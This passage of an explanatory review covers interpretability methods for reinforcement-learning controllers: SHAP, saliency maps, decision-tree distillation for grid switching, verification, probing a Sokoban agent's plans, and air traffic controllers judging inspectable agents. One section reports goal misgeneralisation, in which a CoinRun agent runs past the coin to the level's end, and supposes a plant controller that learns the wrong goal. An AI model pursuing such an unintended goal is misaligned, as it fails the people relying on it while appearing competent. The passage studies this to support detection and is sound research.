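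Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, rejected SHAP for their agent, which charges and discharges a battery in a campus building. They argue that SHAP scores are unstable for RL because a policy depends on sequences of states and actions, but they don't measure the instability. The argument is only partly right, because if an agent has no memory, each command depends only on its present inputs, and SHAP can divide that command among them. The scores can't explain why the command leads to a good result later, since that depends on how the plant responds. Beechey (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, criticised earlier work for neglecting an agent's performance. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) treats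 behaviour, outcomes and predictions as separate things to explain.

Butt and colleagues instead removed one input at a time and trained the agent again. With all its inputs, their best agent earned about 568 euros more than the existing controller on the test data. Without the battery's charge level, it did 294 euros worse than the existing controller. Its gain was only 31 euros without the electricity price, which makes sense, and only 33 euros without humidity, which is hard to explain. A second algorithm did better without humidity than with it. Some of these differences may come from luck in training, and they show what a newly trained agent needs, not how the original agent uses its inputs.

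### Testing explanations by changing the game

Analysts also score the inputs of agents that work from images. The result is a saliency map, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of the image that most influenced the agent's choice. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. Only three of those claims came with further experimental evidence.

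Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims on agents that play Atari games, using versions in which they could move objects and edit the display. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Agents are famous for digging a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. The map was bright around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright patch should follow the tunnel when it moves. But when the researchers shifted or mirrored the bricks, the brightness around the tunnel changed. The agent may have learned to deal with a tunnel in only one place, in which case the map was accurate and people had read too much into it.

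Their next test used the maze game Amidar, where the map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. The researchers froze the displayed score, reset it, made it count down or replaced it with random numbers. The agent did worse by varying amounts, often because it died early, but the score's brightness on the map changed over time in almost the same way as before. Changes in brightness correlated only weakly with changes in performance (coefficients between 0.04 and 0.27).

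The last claim was that enemies in Amidar look brighter on the map when they are near the player. People watching the game had that impression, but measurements over 1,000 frames didn't support it, and moving the enemies nearer or further away had almost no effect. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can help explore an agent's behaviour but can't explain it on their own.

This evidence comes from one training algorithm and two games. A compressor's inputs are also easier to interpret than pixels, because a pressure reading has a plain meaning. But an engineer can make the same mistake with a compressor as was made in Breakout, which was to infer a general rule from scores in a few situations.

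*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied a similar test to SHAP, though in a language model rather than a controller. It compared the SHAP scores of 116 internal features with the effects of altering them. The correlation was 0.26 to 0.28 for the size of a feature's effect and statistically indistinguishable from zero for its direction. SHAP may do better on an agent with seven inputs, but this would need to be tested.

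### A mathematical limit

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that methods like SHAP can do no better than random guessing when people use the scores to infer how a model behaves. The final version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024.

The theorem applies when the scoring method is complete and linear and the models under consideration are varied enough. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the present output and the baseline output. It is linear if, whenever one model's output is the sum of two others' outputs, that model's scores are the sums of theirs. SHAP meets both conditions, and neural networks are easily varied enough.

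A controller with a single input shows how this can happen. Suppose two controllers both command 30% at the baseline pressure of 8.0 bar and 80% at the present pressure of 7.5 bar. By completeness, pressure's score must be 50 in both cases. At 7.4 bar, however, one controller commands 90% and the other switches the compressor off. A neural network could learn either behaviour, and an operator can't tell from the score which one is running the plant.

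The theorem shows that the scores can fail in this way, not that they always do. They remain informative for a linear controller, which responds to a change in the same way everywhere. A plain gradient also still describes the response to a small enough change. The compressor agent may be close to linear in places. When Bezold and colleagues plotted pressure against its SHAP score in one version, the points lay near a straight line. But the plot needed many states to show this, and it is evidence only for the range those states cover.

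Correlated inputs are also hard to rank, even in simple models. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of such inputs can be faithful to the model, stable between equally good models and complete at once. Demand in five seconds and in ten seconds will usually be nearly equal, so the ranking of an agent's forecast values may be close to arbitrary. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring groups of related inputs instead, which would give the whole forecast one score.

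Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and querying the model many times to answer it. An operator might ask whether the compressor command ever drops when the pressure falls from 7.5 to 7.4 bar. A program can calculate the command at both pressures for thousands of combinations of the other inputs and list every combination where it drops. The direct tests on the compressor agent, with fixed pressures and rising demand, did this on a small scale and are better evidence about its behaviour than the SHAP scores.

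### What a plausible set of scores is worth

Defenders of attribution can accept most of this. *Visualizing And Understanding Atari Agents*, an early paper on saliency maps for game-playing agents, presents the maps as a way to see whether an agent makes decisions for the right or wrong reasons. Atrey and colleagues also recommend the maps as a source of hypotheses, provided that researchers state them in a form an experiment could refute.

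Scores can help find faults. Qian and colleagues found that every input of one agent playing Ms. Pac-Man scored near zero because the agent always took the same action. Scores can also suggest what to simulate. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a system that answers an engineer's questions about an agent controlling the water levels in four simulated tanks. It calculates SHAP scores and can also run the simulation with a different action or controller to show what would have happened. They added the other methods because most single methods give only a limited view of an agent.

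Plausible scores justify much less confidence about states that nobody examined. Even if all 120 scored states of the compressor agent had looked sensible and were a fair sample of normal operation, up to 2.5% of states could still look wrong, by the 3/n rule from the Yokkaichi calculation. An agent that decides every five seconds makes 17,280 decisions a day, so it could make more than 400 of them in such states. The sampled states were in fact randomly generated, not recorded from normal operation, so even this weak bound may not hold for the factory. A sensible-looking score also doesn't guarantee a safe command.

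The most useful finding for an operator is probably that the compressor agent depends heavily on the pressure reading. If the gauge sticks at a low value, the agent may keep the compressors running while the real pressure climbs. The operator can test this by freezing the reading in the simulator. Whatever the result, the tanks need a relief valve that opens without a signal from the agent.

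## Replacing a grid-switching network with a readable decision tree

Engineers who can't explain a neural controller can try to replace it with one they can read. The usual choice is a decision tree, a flow chart in which each question compares one input with a threshold and each route ends at a leaf that names an action. In distillation, the tree is trained to imitate a neural network, called the teacher. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, distilled a network that switches connections in a simulated power grid. Their tree kept the grid running longer than the network did.

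### Rerouting power by switching

A power line heats up as it carries more power, so it has a thermal limit. Line loading, written ρ, is the flow on a line divided by that limit. A line is overloaded when ρ exceeds 1, and protection equipment may disconnect it if the overload lasts.

Power divides between the available paths according to how easily each one conducts, so operators can't send it down a chosen line, but they can change the paths. Lines, generators and consumers connect at substations to metal bars called busbars, and if a substation has two busbars, the operator can choose which ones share a bar. Topology control means changing these connections, or switching whole lines in or out, to move power away from overloaded lines.

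Suppose two 50-megawatt generators at one substation supply a city through lines A and B, each with a limit of 60 megawatts. Line A conducts twice as easily as line B. With everything on one busbar, line A carries two thirds of the 100 megawatts, so its loading is 1.11 and line B's is 0.56. The operator then puts one generator and one line on each of two busbars. Each line now carries 50 megawatts, a loading of 0.83. This avoids reducing generation or cutting off customers, although each generator now depends on a single line.

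Switching is also cheaper than paying generators to change their output, as Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) point out in *Learning to Run Power Networks*. The difficulty is the number of choices. On a standard test grid with 14 substations, they count 405 possible actions, or 203 after removing those that only swap the two busbars. Even with 203 actions, there are more than 8 million possible three-step sequences. According to *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (2026), grid operators increasingly use switching but can't practically compare thousands of configurations in real time.

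### The teacher and the tree

Dmitruka and Freivalds used a version of the 14-substation grid with 20 lines and 219 possible actions. They trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units for 200,000 steps. They rewarded survival and spare line capacity and penalised overloads, illegal actions and blackouts. Training skipped calm periods, when there is little to decide.

They then recorded the teacher's choices, but only in stressed states, where at least one line had a loading above 0.85. For each state, they sampled three actions from the probabilities the teacher assigned. They used a standard algorithm to fit a tree with at most 100 leaves to these samples. The teacher had used 149 different actions in these states, but two of them dominated, each rearranging a single substation. This probably made the teacher easier to imitate, since the tree mainly had to learn when to use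 a few common actions.

The tree's action matched the teacher's first choice in 78.3% of the test states and was among its top three in 99.9%. A rule that always chose the most common switch might also match the teacher fairly often, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

In the more useful test, each controller ran the grid in 100 new episodes. Each episode lasted up to three weeks, or 6,048 five-minute steps, and ended early if the grid failed.

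| | No action | Neural teacher | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes that lasted one week | 26 | 72 | 85 |
| Episodes that lasted two weeks | 8 | 53 | 72 |
| Episodes that lasted three weeks | 3 | 37 | 59 |
| Average survival in days | 5.5 | 13.5 | 16.4 |

The tree outperformed the network it was trained to imitate. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that this is because the network, whose training was incomplete, still sometimes chose a poor action at random, while the tree always chooses the same action in the same state. Running the network with its randomness switched off would test this explanation.

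The teacher was also weak. Zetto and colleagues report that, on their version of the 14-substation grid, a well-tuned agent of the same general type kept the grid running for 92% of the available time, and an agent that simulates sequences of switches before acting did so for 98.43%. The distilled tree averaged 78%. The test conditions differ, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that this teacher was not very hard to beat. The grid also failed under the tree's control in 41 of 100 episodes, which no operator of a real grid would accept.

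### A new controller, not an explanation

To find out which inputs mattered, Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled the values of each input and measured the effect on each controller. The teacher relied mainly on line loadings, above all that of line 11, while the tree relied mainly on which busbar each piece of equipment was connected to. As with feature attribution, these scores are hard to interpret when inputs are correlated, but the tree's structure also suggests that it relies on connections. Its first split tests which busbar a single element is connected to. Of its 20 most important inputs, 14 describe connections and only two are line loadings.

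So the tree doesn't explain the network. If the meter on line 11 stuck, the network's actions might change a lot while the tree's hardly changed, and an engineer who used the tree to predict the network's reaction could be badly wrong. An exact translation would avoid this problem, and *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) describes a way to turn a neural controller into a tree that behaves identically. The grid tree, by contrast, differs from the network's first choice in more than a fifth of the test states.

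This matters less if the tree replaces the network, because engineers can then read the controller that runs the grid. But reading it doesn't show that it is safe. In one published scenario, the tree kept the grid running for all three weeks but briefly pushed a line above 1.2 times its limit. The simulator allows short overloads, so this didn't count as a failure. Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that rules about connections may work poorly when the same connections occur under different electrical conditions.

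They call the tree an "interpretable controller candidate, not a safety-certified system" and did not formally verify it. They recommend a conservative fallback and separate filters on the tree's actions, like those other researchers have put around a grid agent. An engineer can read in the tree which switch it will choose, but whether that switch overloads a line depends on flows in the rest of the grid.

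### VIPER, the algorithm behind the approach

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced VIPER, an influential method for distilling controllers into decision trees, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. Their main aim was to make controllers easier to verify formally.

In plain imitation, a tree learns only from states the teacher visited, so it has no guidance once a mistake takes it to a state the teacher never reached. VIPER addresses this with a method from an earlier algorithm, DAGGER. It trains a first tree on the teacher's states and lets that tree control the system. It then records what the teacher would have done in each state the tree reached, adds these examples to the data and trains a new tree. After many rounds, it keeps the best tree.

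VIPER's own contribution is to give each state a weight:

weight(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the total reward the teacher can expect from state s. Q(s, a) is the total if it takes action a first and then continues as usual, and the formula uses the worst action. For a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, the teacher might expect a reward of 100 when the pole is upright, or 98 after the worst action, so the weight is 2. When the pole is about to fall, it might expect 90, or 0 after the worst action, so the weight is 90. VIPER then draws the dangerous state 45 times as often for training, and the tree uses more of its limited size on states where a mistake loses more reward. To play the video game Pong perfectly, a VIPER tree needed 769 nodes (questions and leaves together), while a DAGGER tree needed 7,967. Even so, *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*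 (2023) finds that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible balance of size and performance.

Selecting grid states with a loading above 0.85 is a cruder way to emphasise dangerous states. But Dmitruka and Freivalds collected their data with the teacher in control, not the tree. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, found that collecting data this way produced worse imitations than DAGGER on simple control tasks and simulated robots, so the grid tree could perhaps be improved.

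### Checking a building controller leaf by leaf

Trees are easier to prove things about than networks because each leaf covers a box of states. The tests leading to a leaf set lower or upper limits on some of the inputs, and every state within those limits gets the same action. *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) used this property to check heating and cooling controllers for a simulated five-zone building.

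An and colleagues trained their tree to imitate a planner, which used a neural network's predictions of room temperature to choose the best of 1,000 random sequences of thermostat settings. The planner's choices varied so much that, in identical weather, it had a more than 10% chance of choosing 15 °C and a similar chance of choosing 22 °C. So they ran it repeatedly for each state and trained the tree on its most frequent choice. The tree uses the room temperature, four weather measurements and the number of people present.

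Three requirements apply during occupied hours. If the room is too cold, the thermostat setting must be above the room temperature, and if the room is too warm, the setting must be below it. If the room is comfortable, the probability that it stays comfortable must be at least a chosen value.

Suppose one leaf covers room temperatures from 17 to 19 °C and sets the thermostat to 21 °C. That setting is above every room temperature the leaf covers, so the leaf meets the requirement for cold rooms in any weather. If the leaf set the thermostat to 18 °C, it would violate the requirement when the room is at 18.5 °C, for example.

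The tree for Pittsburgh had 599 leaves, and all of them passed. The tree for Tucson had 1,646, and 88 broke the requirement for cold rooms. The program corrected each of those 88 by changing its setting to the middle of the comfort range. This kind of repair is much harder in a neural network, where changing one number can affect the response to many states.

The proof guarantees the direction of the setting, but the room may still not warm up, since the heater might be too weak or broken. The check may also have a gap. As printed, the algorithm examines only leaves whose whole box lies outside the comfort range, so it would skip a leaf that covers 19 to 21 °C when the range starts at 20 °C, although the accompanying text describes a broader check.

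An and colleagues only estimated how often the third requirement is met, by sampling states and predicting the next temperature. The room was predicted to stay comfortable in 94.6% of cases in Pittsburgh and 95.1% in Tucson. They argue that checking one 15-minute step is equivalent to checking many, but this is true only if no step ever fails. If failures were independent, a 94.6% chance per step would give only a 33% chance of staying comfortable for five hours. Real failures probably cluster, so the true chance may be higher.

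In the simulator, the trees saved about 150 kilowatt-hours in Pittsburgh and 72 in Tucson over one January, compared with the building's standard controller. The best earlier method saved 130 and 33. The headline claim of 68.4% more savings is roughly the average of the improvements over that method, 15% in Pittsburgh and 121% in Tucson.

### From one decision to many

The thermostat requirements are one-step properties, which concern a single decision. Operators also need closed-loop properties, which describe where a series of decisions leads, and proving these requires a model of the plant.

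Bastani and colleagues tried this on a simplified Pong in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle. A tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in 50 test games. But a program that searches for counterexamples found that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss a ball that started near the edge. The researchers found a clearly bad action in that part of the tree and added one question to prevent it. The program then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Every check took about five seconds or less.

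They also checked how far a tree's inputs can change before its action changes, which took under 3 seconds for each of five states in Pong. For a neural controller, an early program for verifying neural networks took 12 to 649 seconds on four of these states and timed out on the fifth after an hour.

They also used approximate equations of motion to prove properties of two trees that balance a pole on a cart. The first always brings the cart and pole back to their target position if they start very close to it. For the second, which moves the cart to the right, they proved only that the pole stays up for the first 10 time steps. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) show how little a 10-step proof covers. They start with a box of all possible starting states, cut it along the tree's thresholds, use the equations of motion to move each piece forward one step, and repeat. They tested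 three VIPER trees and three trees trained by another method, all with nearly perfect average rewards. All six passed for 10 steps, but none passed for 200. One tree failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a failure.

The pieces multiply as the number of steps, inputs and leaves grows. The cart has only four inputs, yet when König and colleagues tried to prove safety for longer periods, most attempts ran out of memory before step 200. A similar proof for the grid tree looks much harder, because its inputs include 20 line loadings and future electricity demand is uncertain.

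### Should high-stakes systems use only readable models?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should build interpretable models from the start instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that always agreed with the black box could replace it, but one that agrees 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell when. Even a close imitation may use different inputs from the original, as the grid tree does.

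Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data. Interpreting the models helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions. Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version of the proposal would require organisations to report how well interpretable models perform.

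Rudin's examples mostly involve prediction, and a controller is harder to replace because its actions affect the states it must handle next. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled ten agents into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. Most of the trees performed about as well as the original agents, and one landed a simulated spacecraft better than the original did. But on two simulated robots, the trees earned 44% and 54% less reward. Bastani and colleagues lost only 4% on a similar robot, but their tree had 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to understand. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) also disputes a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but accepts that very small models almost always lose some accuracy.

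Size alone can make a tree hard to understand. A person can follow one decision through a deep tree, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't work out such a tree's actions for themselves. Kohler and colleagues note that a compact neural network can be easier to read as a whole than a large tree. An and colleagues call their trees fully interpretable, but few building managers would read 1,646 leaves. Some tasks allow small trees. The home-energy controllers in *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) contain at most four questions, and Ringer and Tokic cut a tree for the cart-pole task to six leaves without losing performance.

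People can also misread a short controller. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes a readable program for rolling steel with a "conservative" branch that never runs, because an earlier line always ends the calculation first. An engineer who skimmed the code could easily believe that the controller had a cautious mode. The paper also uses automated checks, since nobody can inspect dozens of candidate programs for every combination of inputs.

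Trees also need individually meaningful inputs, which single pixels usually aren't. Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem in Pong by giving the tree the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle. Kohler and colleagues found that the number of inputs was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be, and none of their simple policies could master a game with 180 inputs. The larger grids in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* have up to 118 substations, and real transmission networks have thousands of connection points.

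Rudin's proposed rule would exclude the neural teacher in the 14-substation grid, because the tree outperformed it. The rule would exclude the much stronger agent of Zetto and colleagues only if someone could build a readable controller that also survives about 98% of the time. An and colleagues successfully distilled a planner, which makes such a controller conceivable, but a tree that fails in 41 of 100 episodes is far below that survival rate.

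## Reading the plan inside a puzzle-playing agent

Distillation replaces a neural network with a readable controller. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what the network's own internal numbers represent and how it computes a decision from them. Researchers have done this in detail for very few RL agents. The best-studied ones play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

### The puzzle and the network

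A Sokoban level is a small grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player moves one square at a time and wins by getting every box onto a target. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so pushing a box into a corner can make the level unsolvable.

The agents are Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) networks, built without a model of the game or a search procedure. Each network has three layers, and each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the grid. The network updates these numbers three times before each move. DRC agents solve more levels if they have to stand still for the first few moves, which suggests that they use the time to plan. But this behaviour alone can't rule out that they rely on a large set of learned rules of thumb.

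### Finding the planned moves

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) starts with a guess about what a plan would have to contain. For each square, the plan might record the direction from which the agent will next step onto that square, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each record can take one of five values, which are up, down, left, right and never.

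They tested this guess with linear probes, which are very simple classifiers trained on a network's internal numbers. A probe calculates a score for each value k:

score of k = w_k · g

Here g is the list of 32 numbers for one square, and w_k is a list of 32 weights. The dot means multiplying the lists item by item and adding the results. The probe's answer is the value with the highest score. Bush and colleagues fitted the weights on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others, using the agent's later moves as the correct answers.

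The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. The comparison is needed because a probe might compute part of the solution itself instead of reading it from the agent. The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets, though an arrow is sometimes missing.

The arrows also change before the agent moves. Routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet. If the first route is impossible, a longer one often replaces it. The plans became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five moves. In one set of levels, an obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs later. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but three moves of standing still when it was 14.

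### Changing the plan

A probe can detect information that a network stores but never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the stored plan and watched what the agent did. To write "left" into a square, they added the weights w_left to that square's numbers.

Suppose a square has only two numbers, g = (1, 2), and the weights are w_left = (2, −1) and w_never = (0, 1). "Left" scores 0 and "never" scores 2, so the probe predicts "never". Adding w_left changes the numbers to (3, 1). "Left" now scores 5 and "never" scores 1. The probe's prediction was bound to change because the edit uses the probe's own weights, so the test is whether the agent now goes left.

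The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They wrote "never" along the short route and the right direction at the start of the long one. The edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route, which it wouldn't normally take. For comparison, they repeated the test with random weights of similar size.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own path, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
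| Agent's own path, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

These results are strong, with two reservations. Each row covers 200 levels, but they are rotations and reflections of only 25 designs. Part of the effect also comes from the "never" edits, which block the short route. Without them, the success rate fell, especially for the agent's own path.

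Another test used 200 levels that the agent always failed unless it had extra time. Writing a suitable move into its memory let it solve some of them without the extra time. This is good evidence that the agent uses the stored plan, since random damage to its memory would rarely help it solve a level.

### How the network builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler code in another DRC agent. The agent's three layers have 96 channels in total, each with one number per square. The researchers inspected every channel and found 59 that hold parts of a route. One kind has high values wherever the agent will push a box to the right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can store two different pushes for the same square.

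Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier moves cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3%.

Editing the channels directly also worked better than edits based on probes. Changing the channels for the agent's own movement produced the intended next move in 53.2% of trials, compared with 20.7% using probes. For box movement, the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had partly relied on numbers that were merely correlated with the plan.

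The weights between channels make a route grow by extending a "right" value to the next square on the right, where the box would end up, in each round of calculation. Weaker weights turn a route around a corner. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. If two routes compete for one box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. In one level, the researchers forced the values at a wall to be positive, and the network drew a route through the wall.

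This account helped the researchers repair a fault. The agent was trained on 10-by-10 grids and failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15. The route values weakened as the route got longer, so distant boxes and targets never connected. Multiplying the weights that maintain the route by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. Larger increases sometimes made the plan chaotic.

Input scores couldn't have led to this repair. A SHAP score might show that a wall affected the agent's next move, but it wouldn't show a route stored for 20 moves later or the weights that let that route fade. Bush and colleagues also avoided saliency maps because different people can interpret the same map differently.

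Much of the network remains unexplained. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't label 21 of the channels, and they don't know how the agent decides to leave one box halfway and move another. Shifting the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, can switch it to a different plan for no apparent reason. When Bush and colleagues removed walls during a game to open shortcuts, their agent sometimes kept to the old route. Taufeeque and colleagues found the main mechanisms in four more networks, but these were all DRC agents playing Sokoban.

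### When the agent learns a different goal

The reward in Sokoban deducts 0.1 for every move, so a shorter solution scores higher. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels don't record length. The network chooses whichever route connects first, which is usually a short one. When they inserted two unfinished routes that each needed two more squares, the agent chose a 13-square route over a 7-square one.

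This difference between reward and behaviour is harmless, but *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a more serious one. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

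They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. The reward in CoinRun was correct, unlike the faulty rewards that Pan and colleagues studied. But "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level, so training couldn't distinguish between them.

A plant controller could make the same mistake. If electricity was always cheapest at night during training, an agent rewarded for low bills might learn to run equipment at night rather than when the price is low. It would do well until the tariff changed, then still run the equipment competently but at the wrong hours.

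The agent missed the coin far less often when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), another agent learned to pursue the coin by continuing to train on the changed levels without reward information. All these remedies require someone to know which feature of the training conditions might change.

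### Could inspection have revealed the wrong goal?

Langosco and colleagues also examined their agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates the reward still to come. A separate part, the actor, chooses the moves. They compared the critic's estimates for 950 images with and without a coin. The estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the coin made no measurable difference. An engineer who ran this check before releasing the agent would have had a clear warning.

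But the critic poorly predicted what the agent would do instead. Its estimates peaked just before the end wall, suggesting the agent would head for the wall and stop. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it reached that point. The actor had learned to keep moving right, so an engineer who read only the critic would have inferred the wrong goal.

Reading the actor's planned moves might not have helped either. On the training levels, the route to the coin is also the route to the right-hand end, so even perfectly accurate arrows would have looked correct. To tell the two goals apart, the engineer would have to change the picture, for instance by removing the coin. But an engineer who thought of that could just as easily move the coin and watch the agent play, which is a more direct test.

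Inspection would be most valuable if it exposed a problem that nobody had thought to test for. To find such a problem in CoinRun, an engineer would have to trace what starts and steers the actor's plan, as Taufeeque and colleagues did for targets and walls in Sokoban, and notice that the coin has little effect on it. This seems possible in principle, but the CoinRun experiments didn't include it.

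### Why automatic reading is hard

Taufeeque and colleagues labelled the network's channels by hand. Larger networks would need programs that find circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of this task are intractable.

An ideal circuit would be the smallest set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network. Even for a single input, deciding whether such a set exists below a given size is NP-complete, as is checking a neural network for a stated property. Finding a set that works for every input is believed to be harder. The difficulty remains even if the network has few layers or the set only has to be close to the smallest.

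Some easier questions can be answered quickly. For example, a program can find a set of neurons that reproduces the output for one input, and identify one neuron that the set needs to do so. The rest of the set may include many neurons that contribute nothing.

These proofs concern the worst case, and real networks could be easier to read, though Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far suggests otherwise. For an operator, the gap between one input and all inputs is probably the most important part of the result, because a circuit may match the controller in every recorded state and still differ from it in a new one.

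Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how often this happens in small image-recognition networks. They first found circuits by checking sample inputs, which took less than a third of a second on average. Only 9.5% to 46.5% of these circuits, depending on the set of images, were guaranteed to stay close to the full network's output when the inputs changed slightly. Using formal verification during the search raised the figure to 100%. The verified circuits were only slightly larger, but finding one took between 3 and 50 minutes on average.

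Such a proof guarantees that the explanation matches the network near the chosen inputs. The network's decision there may still be a bad one.

### Infrastructure controllers

No one appears to have published a comparable study of an infrastructure controller. The closest recent work uses other methods. Dmitruka and Freivalds replaced their grid network with a decision tree, and Butt and colleagues retrained their battery agent without some of its inputs. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) also uses decision trees.

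A small first attempt could use the compressed-air agent, which has a memory of earlier inputs that its SHAP scores don't cover. An engineer could train a probe on that memory to predict whether the fixed-speed compressor will start within the next minute, then edit the memory in the simulator and see whether the start time changes.

Other controllers may be harder to read than the Sokoban agents. A DRC network keeps separate numbers for each square, so researchers knew where to look for a route. The grid network that Dmitruka and Freivalds distilled has no such layout. It may not contain a plan, since a controller can perform well by reacting to current conditions. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different kind of network playing Sokoban and in a DRC agent playing a version of Pac-Man, but they don't establish whether ordinary agents learn to plan in ordinary tasks.

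## How air traffic controllers and grid operators judged agents they could inspect

Nobody seems to have read a plan inside a neural network that runs infrastructure, but some agents store their plans in a form that people can read. Project Bluebird has built such agents for air traffic control. Its partners are the University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute and NATS, which provides air traffic control in the UK. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports what professional controllers said as they watched two of the agents direct simulated traffic.

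### Two agents and their displays

An air traffic controller is responsible for a block of airspace called a sector, and keeps aircraft apart by issuing clearances, which are instructions to change heading or height. In the simulated sector, aircraft had to stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the two agents, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk uses a decision tree of rules that its designers wrote after interviewing experts and studying training material. Some rules keep aircraft apart, and others shorten routes and reduce the time spent below cruising height. Falcon treats each aircraft's route as a series of points, each with a height. It adjusts the points with an evolutionary algorithm, which generates many variations and builds on the best,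 until it finds safe, efficient routes.

When a controller selected an aircraft, the screen highlighted the "relevant" aircraft, meaning those that limit where the selected one can safely go. Falcon's screen also showed the planned routes, which Hawk's could not do because Hawk chooses only the next clearance. Both screens listed recent clearances.

Neither agent learned by RL, so the study can't show whether people can understand an RL policy. It is closer to a best case, because the screens showed what the agents actually calculated. A neural policy usually has no list of relevant aircraft to display. Its designers would have to estimate one, for instance with SHAP scores, and the estimate could be wrong.

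### What the controllers said

The controllers commented aloud as they watched. Procter and colleagues call their findings preliminary and don't say how many controllers took part.

The highlighted aircraft helped controllers find errors. In one exercise, Hawk treated an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers disagreed because the speed difference was only 12 knots, which one of them called "basically nothing". At that rate, the faster aircraft gains one nautical mile every five minutes. The display let the controllers see that Hawk was too cautious and why.

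But a display can also leave an action unexplained. Hawk kept giving headings to one aircraft long after a competent controller would have let it navigate for itself, and the controllers couldn't work out why. They found Falcon harder to follow than Hawk, even though Falcon's screen showed more. They liked seeing complete plans, but one said of the display that "it is a lot to interpret".

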